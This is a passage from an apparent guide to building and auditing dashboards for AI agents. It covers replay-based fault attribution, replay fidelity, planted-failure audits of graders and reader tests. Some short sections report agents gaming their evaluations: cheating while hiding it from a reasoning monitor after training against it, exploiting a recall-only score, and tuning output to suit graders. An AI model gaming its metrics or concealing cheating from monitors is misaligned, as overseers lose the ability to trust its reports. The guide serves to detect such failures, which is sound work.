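The weak point is the validation rule, because the main results don't include placebo replays. If an agent recovers by itself with probability q, an edit that does nothing will still be "validated" with probability

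3q²(1 − q) + q³

This is 57% for the lamp refund, where q is about 0.55, and 19% if q is 0.28, the average at random steps in ReplayRCA. The DoVer agents may have recovered less often. On the mixed GAIA tasks, two methods that had the system criticise and revise its final answer rescued none of 26 failed cases. But these methods started from the end of the run, so their results don't show how often an unedited replay from the suspected step would have succeeded.

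Luan and colleagues used a stronger comparison. Their software looked for suspicious steps, restored the run at the first clearly suspicious one and gave the agent an instruction suited to the problem. This repaired 20.1% of the 536 failures with a single replay. Single replays from a random step, without information about the fault, repaired 3.7%, and replays from the last step repaired 1.3%. Luck therefore explains little of the 20.1%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction, because the random replays had neither.

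Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. A diagram that ends at the first successful edit doesn't show that the others exist.

### Deciding a step again

Engineers can rerun an agent's decision instead of inventing a correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that keeps every action before a chosen step, reruns the same model at that step, and lets the agent continue from there. The software repeats this many times and counts how often the bad outcome disappears.

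The difficulty is that the agent also makes every later decision again. Suppose that in another failed refund, the only important mistake was the agent's choice of policy at step 3. The replays might succeed at these rates (again invented):

| Step decided again | Replays that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the customer's identity | 60% |
| 2. Find the order | 60% |
| 3. Choose the policy | 60% |
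| 4. Request the payment | 10% |
| 5. Reply to the customer | 1% |

A replay from step 1 or 2 gives the agent another chance at step 3, which is the only reason those steps look as important as step 3. A bar chart of these rates would mislead anyone who didn't know this.

Shah solves this by choosing the last step with a detectable effect, one whose 95% interval excludes zero. After that step, deciding again no longer rescues the run. With 20 replays per step, this gives the right answer here, because the two successes expected at step 4 are too few for a detectable effect. Shah calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. With two successes in 20, about 12% of those samples contain no successes, so the interval includes zero.

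More replays change the answer:

| Replays per step | Expected successes at step 4 | Expected successes at step 5 | Last step with a detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. The result changes because, with enough replays, even a 1% chance of rescue becomes detectable. The engineers could prevent this by choosing a minimum effect of, say, 20 points in advance, which would keep the answer at step 3.

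The rule also picks the last step at which the run could still be saved, which may come after the mistake. Placebo replays from step 4 of the lamp refund keep the $14 payment and let the agent decide again from step 5. Since 11 of 20 replays succeeded, the rule would pick step 5, the reply, even though the agent chose the wrong amount at step 3.

Comparing neighbouring steps avoids both problems. In the table of rates, the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it decides again from step 3, and 10% of the time when it keeps the original step 3 and decides again from step 4. The 50-point difference measures the effect of step 3 itself. The same subtraction gives zero for steps 1 and 2, and 9 points for step 4. This is the placebo comparison with a new decision instead of an edit.

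### When two mistakes cause one failure

Testing one step at a time can fail when mistakes interact. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent uses an outdated policy and also skips its check of the amount. Each time it decides again, it makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other:

| What the replay keeps | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes | 100% |
| One mistake, with the other step decided again | 30% |
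| Neither, with both steps decided again | 9% |

Redoing the decision at either step while keeping the other mistake cuts the failure rate by 70 points, from 100% to 30%. Redoing both decisions cuts it by 91 points, to 9%. Each mistake therefore seems to explain most of the failure, but the two separate effects add up to 140 points, more than the total fall. If the other decision has already been redone, each mistake accounts for only 21 points (30 − 9), and the two add up to 42.

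Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among the things that jointly produced it. They average each contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. Here there are two orders, and each mistake contributes 70 points when it comes first and 21 when it comes second:

(70 + 21) / 2 = 45.5 points

The two values add up to 91, so the calculation counts nothing twice. Shah tested the software on a three-step model with this structure and an irrelevant third step. The estimated values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

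If a run contains two mistakes and either is enough to ruin it, a one-step test misses both, because correcting one leaves the other in place. In ReplayRCA, five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model with a single action, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

Shapley values take a lot of computation. A five-step run has 32 combinations of steps to keep or decide again, and a 66-step run has more than 10¹⁹, so Shah's software estimates the values from a sample of step orderings. Some combinations also make little sense for real agents. For example, if the agent decides step 2 again and finds a different order, a replay that keeps the original step 4 will still pay $14 for the lamp.

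Shah validated both methods only on small synthetic models with known causes. Any method of this type should pass such a test, but passing doesn't show how well it works on real agents. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, and Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

### Why a restored run may not be the original one

To restore the lamp refund, the shop needs the order database, the policy page, the clock, the login details and the payment service as they were at step 4. A copy that passes all the engineers' checks can still behave differently from the original.

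Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored each into five copies and compared how the runs continued:

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
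| Restored copies with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the random stream's position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Software takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence. The original run had already used part of that sequence, but the restored copies started again from the beginning. The copies therefore all had the same tool failures, which often differed from those in the original run. An engineer who only compared the copies with each other would have concluded that the replay was exact.

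The differences never changed the final grade, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked. These differences might be harmless for someone who only needs to know whether a run passed. But a language model could react differently to an extra error, and the researchers didn't measure that.

Exact repetition isn't always necessary. If the edited and placebo replays start from the same restored state, the comparison is fair for that state, even if the state differs from the original. But the result may not apply to the run the customer experienced. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure and publish how often restored runs agree with the originals, and they found no earlier study of this kind that had done so.

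What counts as agreement makes a big difference. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They did this with the recorded settings, and again with the random stream reset before every action:

| What had to match the original | Matches, recorded settings | Matches, stream reset each time |
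|---|---|---|
| Printed results, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap of 26 runs under the strictest check shrinks to four when printed results don't have to match. Most of the mismatches were only in the text about when a login expired. The remaining four runs had real differences in the database that didn't affect the verdict.

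Even the strictest check can miss a difference that changes how the app later responds. The researchers took one run that passed this check under both settings and added a short program that logged out and then tried to use the run's first login token. With the recorded settings, the agent's latest token was different from the first, so the first still worked after logout. With the stream reset each time, the two tokens were identical, so logging out cancelled the first token and the app rejected the request. The researchers chose this case to show that the problem can happen, so it doesn't show how often it does.

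The world outside the copy can change as well. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. In the simulated environment that Froger and colleagues built, the clock keeps running while the model generates a reply, so if the model is slower in a replay, an email could arrive at an earlier step. The model may also answer the same request differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of identical requests to a model hosted by another company, and the two answers differed in every pair. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls produced the same answers when repeated. With a hosted model, the shop will usually need many replays instead of one exact copy.

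### What to show beside a branch

A panel for the lamp refund could look like this, with invented results for the replay check:

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit tested | Step 4: pay $40 instead of $14 |
| Edited replays | 14 of 20 succeeded |
| Placebo replays | 11 of 20 succeeded |
| Difference | +15 points (95% interval −15 to +45) |
| Other replays | One earlier edited replay, which succeeded |
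| Replay check | Results of steps 1 to 3 matched the recording in 40 of 40 replays |
| Simulated | Payment service, customer emails |

The earlier replay has its own line because its success was the reason for the test. Adding it to the 14 would make the edit look slightly better than the new evidence does. The engineers should also choose the number of replays in advance. If they keep adding replays until the interval excludes zero, they will sometimes find an effect that isn't there.

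The diagram should include every branch that ran, with failed ones as visible as successful ones. If there are too many to draw, one line per edit with a count is enough. Repeated attempts at the real task should appear in the order they happened, with a mark on any that made a payment or sent a message. Jarmak recommends keeping the files and logs of failed attempts where possible, because deleting them removes evidence of why the attempts failed.

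Dashboards also need to count the replays that fail the check. In the study by Liu and Lu, only one of the 30 runs with repeated logins passed the strictest check with the recorded settings, while all 41 other runs did. A dashboard that dropped the failed replays without reporting them would have shown almost only the simpler runs.

Readers can use the list of simulated services to see which problems couldn't have occurred in a replay. If the simulated payment service accepts every request, an edited replay can't show what happens when the real service declines the $40 or pays it twice.

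## Checking a dashboard before people rely on it

The person who built the refund dashboard knows that "96% success" leaves out 100 unfinished runs but may have stopped noticing the omission, and a manager who opens the dashboard for the first time doesn't know about it. Someone other than the builder should review the dashboard before it goes into use. The review below covers the software first, then the readers, the incentives the dashboard creates and the notes on each panel.

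### Planting failures with known answers

The reviewer prepares runs with known outcomes, sends them through the normal logging and grading in a copy of the shop's systems, and counts how many of the failures the dashboard shows. Some of the runs should be successes, because a dashboard that marked every run as a failure would otherwise get a perfect score.

Suppose the reviewer submits 100 tasks, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail in four different ways (these results are invented):

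| Planted failure | Shown as a failure | What the gap reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a refund but never requests the payment | 2 of 10 | The grader checks payments it finds in the trace but usually overlooks a missing one |
| The agent refunds the wrong amount or the wrong customer | 6 of 10 | The grader checks the amount but not who received it |
| The run times out | 0 of 10 | The panel counts only finished runs |
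| The trace disappears before grading | 0 of 10 | Nobody compares the number of traces with the number of assigned tasks |

If all 60 good runs pass, the panel shows 72 passes in 80 finished runs, or "90% success, 8 failures", although the true success rate is 60%.

Testing one timeout and one lost trace would have revealed those two gaps, because a fixed rule removes every such run. The grader is less predictable, so testing it takes more cases. Even if it had caught ten out of ten wrong refunds, it could still be missing up to 26% of them, since a grader with that miss rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

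Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran a larger test of this kind on language models that diagnose traces. They planted ten kinds of fault, 25 times each, in five agent applications, and added 25 clean runs. Five models each gave a ranked list of possible faults. When a tool had returned an error, every model included that fault in its top three guesses in at least 23 of the 25 cases. When a guardrail had been bypassed, meaning a forbidden request got through a check that should have blocked it, no model included that fault in its top three in more than one of 25 cases. The trace records the bypassed check as an ordinary "pass", so nothing in it looks wrong.

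The smallest model was the best at spotting one kind of fault, an oversized response, but the clean runs showed that it was mostly raising false alarms. It recognised only one of the 25 as clean.

A planted fault also has to take effect, so Zhang and colleagues compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and repaired the planting software when the fault had made no difference. *CatchBench* (2026) requires, among other things, that a planted fault match a documented kind of failure and that no trivial method can detect it. One of its own faults was too easy to detect because the editing left a marker that a simple program found every time.

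The same method can test individual alarms. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant system with 827 automated checks. Wu deliberately broke the system to confirm that each new check would fire. One did not, which led to the discovery that 67 checks had been passing for months while running an empty piece of code.

Planted failures can cover only problems that somebody has thought of. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its self-test, which measures whether its checks catch the faults they were built to catch. Wu reviewed 15 past incidents and found that the existing checks would have fully caught none of them in advance. For 13 of them, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of any repeats. People reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures. That share comes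 from one system, and from incidents that its automated checks had by definition missed, but it is still a good reason for the reviewer to read ordinary refund conversations that the grader passed for half an hour.

### Asking readers what they would conclude

After fixing these faults, the reviewer shows the display to the people who will use it. Asking them whether it is clear isn't enough. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of charts used ChatGPT to make some and rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each.

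It is better to ask what readers would conclude and do. For the original refund panel, with its red step 4, the questions could include:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How many runs did the grader mark as failed? | 36 |
| What share of the week's customers got the right refund? | This can't be told from here |
| Did step 4 cause this run to fail? | This can't be told from here |
| Is the agent better than it was last week? | This can't be told from here |
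| Would you stop having staff check refunds? | Not on this evidence |

Some questions should have a definite answer, because otherwise a reader could score well by always choosing "can't be told". The reviewer should also decide the right answers before readers see the questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) offered "insufficient information" as an option in one of their studies and realised only while running it that this was a valid answer for several tasks.

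A good way to write an unanswerable question is to find two failures that look identical on the display but have different causes. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built pairs of traces like this and asked five language models where each failure began. Even with a prompt telling them to check whether the evidence was sufficient, two of the models named a single origin every time. Any such answer was a guess, even when it was right. Zhu and Pu also found that traces cut down to the fields of common monitoring standards were enough to detect almost every failure, but the models then found the step where it began at most 0.5% of the time. A refund reviewer could use one run in which the agent misread the current policy and another in which it correctly read an outdated one, provided both produce the same red step on the panel.

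The test doesn't need many people to find a common misreading. If 30% of users would draw a particular wrong conclusion, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten readers will draw it.

### Do trace views help people find errors?

Three studies from 2026 each compared a new way of showing traces with an existing one. *From Watching to Steering*, by Yan, Lei and colleagues, tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a tree. *AgentGUI*, by Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, tested a dashboard for long-running agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a design that linked the trace to a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

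| Study | People | Correct, old and new display | Time per question, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 76% and 95% | 100 s and 44 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 80% and 93% | 145 s and 90 s |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 73% and 77% | 233 s and 221 s |

The first two results are good evidence that a better layout helps people find things in a trace, although one participant's score of 50% on the old display accounts for part of the difference in the AgentGUI study. Participants in both studies answered questions about the trace's contents, such as what the agent did or where an error occurred. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to judge whether the agent's final answer was right, which is harder.

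Participants judged 24 wrong answers and 24 right ones with each design. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the wrong answers with either design, so the four-point gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more of the right answers. With the new design, their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green tick for any requirement listed as met in the agent's trace, even if the agent had not met it.

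An earlier study by the same researchers compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks, again with 12 people. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that cited screenshots and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is worrying for a dashboard built around timelines.

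People notice visible errors much more easily than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed a fault when the automated checks failed, but when the faulty code passed, they often missed the fault and felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. A reader test should therefore include a silent failure and score what people find, not how carefully they say they looked.

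People also tend to follow an AI system's suggestion when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low followed its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people an AI fact-checker's overall judgment helped them most when it was correct and harmed them most when it was wrong, and did not improve accuracy overall.

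Explanations don't necessarily solve this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that showing more of an AI system's reasoning made people follow its advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. As the paper points out, following the advice more often is enough to raise accuracy if the system is usually right. A reader test at the shop could be misleading for the same reason, since about 95% of the passed runs really were successes. Like the grader audit, the test needs enough bad runs and separate scores for good and bad runs.

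### When the headline becomes a target

A metric can become less accurate once people or agents gain from raising it. The refund panel's success rate is easy to inflate because it leaves out unfinished runs. Suppose engineers change the agent so that it gives up on difficult requests, and 30 of the 36 runs marked as failures now time out instead. The success rate rises to 864 / 870, or 99.3%, even though no more customers get the right refund than before.

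Jarmak describes a loophole in CodeProbe, her tool for testing coding agents on tasks from her own repositories. One of its scores measured only recall, the share of relevant material that an agent returned, so an agent could get a perfect 1.0 by returning the whole repository. She withdrew that score after a day and made the default a score that also penalises irrelevant material. If ten files in a repository of 1,000 were relevant, returning everything would now score about 0.02. Jarmak warns that agents can still exploit the new score, for example by shaping their output to suit the evaluator.

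Optimisation can also damage the monitoring. Jarmak cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a language model read coding agents' written reasoning and caught much more cheating than it could from their actions alone. When the researchers trained agents hard against this monitor, the agents kept cheating but their reasoning looked innocent. The shop could get a similar effect without training, by trying many prompts and keeping the one the grader flags least.

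The best protection is an independent sample. Each month, someone who gains nothing from a high success rate picks 200 finished runs at random, including ones the grader passed, and people review them without seeing the grader's verdict. The dashboard then shows the gap between the two rates (again invented):

| Month | Headline | Reviewed sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 4 points |
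| 2 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| 3 | 98% | 91% | 7 points |
| 4 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

The sample's fall from 92% to 88% could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 2. But if the headline still tracked quality, the sample should have risen by about three points. Instead, the gap between the two has widened by seven points, with an interval of about 1 to 13.

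A wider gap may mean that the agent has found a weakness in the grader, the reviewers have become stricter, or the requests have changed. Jarmak advises finding the cause before adjusting the pass mark, and not using the score for release decisions until then. This is sensible advice, but there is little evidence of how well it works, because her system for blocking results when a score stops tracking later outcomes has never run on live data.

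### Notes beside each panel

Each panel needs a few notes so that a reader doesn't have to ask the builder what it means. For the refund panel, they could be:

| Note | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of finished runs that the grader passed |
| Denominator | 900 finished runs, from 1,000 assigned tasks |
| Exclusions | 100 unfinished runs |
| Grader | Version 3, which passed 15 of 25 bad runs in its audit |
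| Last audit | 12 October 2026 |
| Can't support | Removing human checks, or blaming a particular step for a failure |

Builders are most likely to omit the last note. It should name specific decisions, since "interpret with caution" gives a manager nothing to act on. For example, the note on a panel with a Princeton reliability score could say that the score doesn't support exposing the agent to hostile users, because Rabanser and colleagues tested natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

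### Which warnings readers act on

One objection is that few people read such notes, and that those who do will take longer to reach a decision. This is partly true. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents by spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants still found the amount of material overwhelming, and most ignored a short summary written to help them.

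Some signals do change what people conclude, such as the failed checks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs for high-stakes decisions and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. People shown visual explanations or charts of the AI's performance found it hard to reject wrong outputs. This favours specific warnings about the case being reviewed over general background on the system. But a confidence figure helps only if it is well calibrated, and agents' ratings of their own work often aren't.

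Language models increasingly write the summaries that managers read, so how they respond to warnings matters too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents given a plain warning that a number had failed a consistency check still reported it in 64% of runs. In runs with a warning, a short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70% to 18%. The effect may be larger or smaller for people, but giving them that option takes little effort.

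The same paper describes software that withholds a result when an exact check fails repeatedly, and only warns when the check could be mistaken. A dashboard can follow the same rule. Missing traces can be counted exactly, so if 12 are missing, the panel should show "12 records missing" instead of the percentage. If a statistical test suggests that the mix of requests has changed, a warning beside the number is enough.

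Most of the notes can sit behind a click. The denominator and any warning that would change the decision belong next to the number, in the same size of type. Better still, the shop can replace the headline with one that needs less explaining, such as "about 831 of 1,000 tasks correct (estimate)". The extra reading time matters little for a decision about removing human checks, though it would be a nuisance on a screen that staff glance at every few minutes.

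The reviewer can test whether the notes work by showing them to only half the readers. If the notes cut the share of readers who draw a wrong conclusion from 60% to 30%, the test would need about 42 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most teams don't have that many readers, so they will usually have to settle for watching a few people use the panel and asking what they noticed.

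### The checklist

Any "no" should lead to a fix or to a note on the panel.

1. Did someone other than the builder carry out this review?
2. Did every kind of planted failure appear on the display?
3. Did the successful control runs appear as successes?
4. Do the passed, failed, unknown and unfinished runs add up to the number of assigned tasks?
5. Does every percentage have its denominator beside it?
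6. Has someone measured how often the current version of the grader passes bad runs?
7. Do comparisons over time show an interval for the change and account for changes in the mix of tasks?
8. Do severe failures have their own line, outside any average?
9. Does every step labelled as a cause have edited replays and placebo replays to support it?
10. Did the intended readers recognise the questions that the display can't answer?
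11. Did they get the answerable questions right?
12. Did they spot the silent failures in the test?
13. Does someone who gains nothing from a high score review a random sample that includes passed runs?
14. Does the dashboard show the gap between that sample and the headline?
15. Does the panel withhold its number when records are missing?
16. Does each panel name the decisions it can't support?
17. Has the team set a date for the next review?
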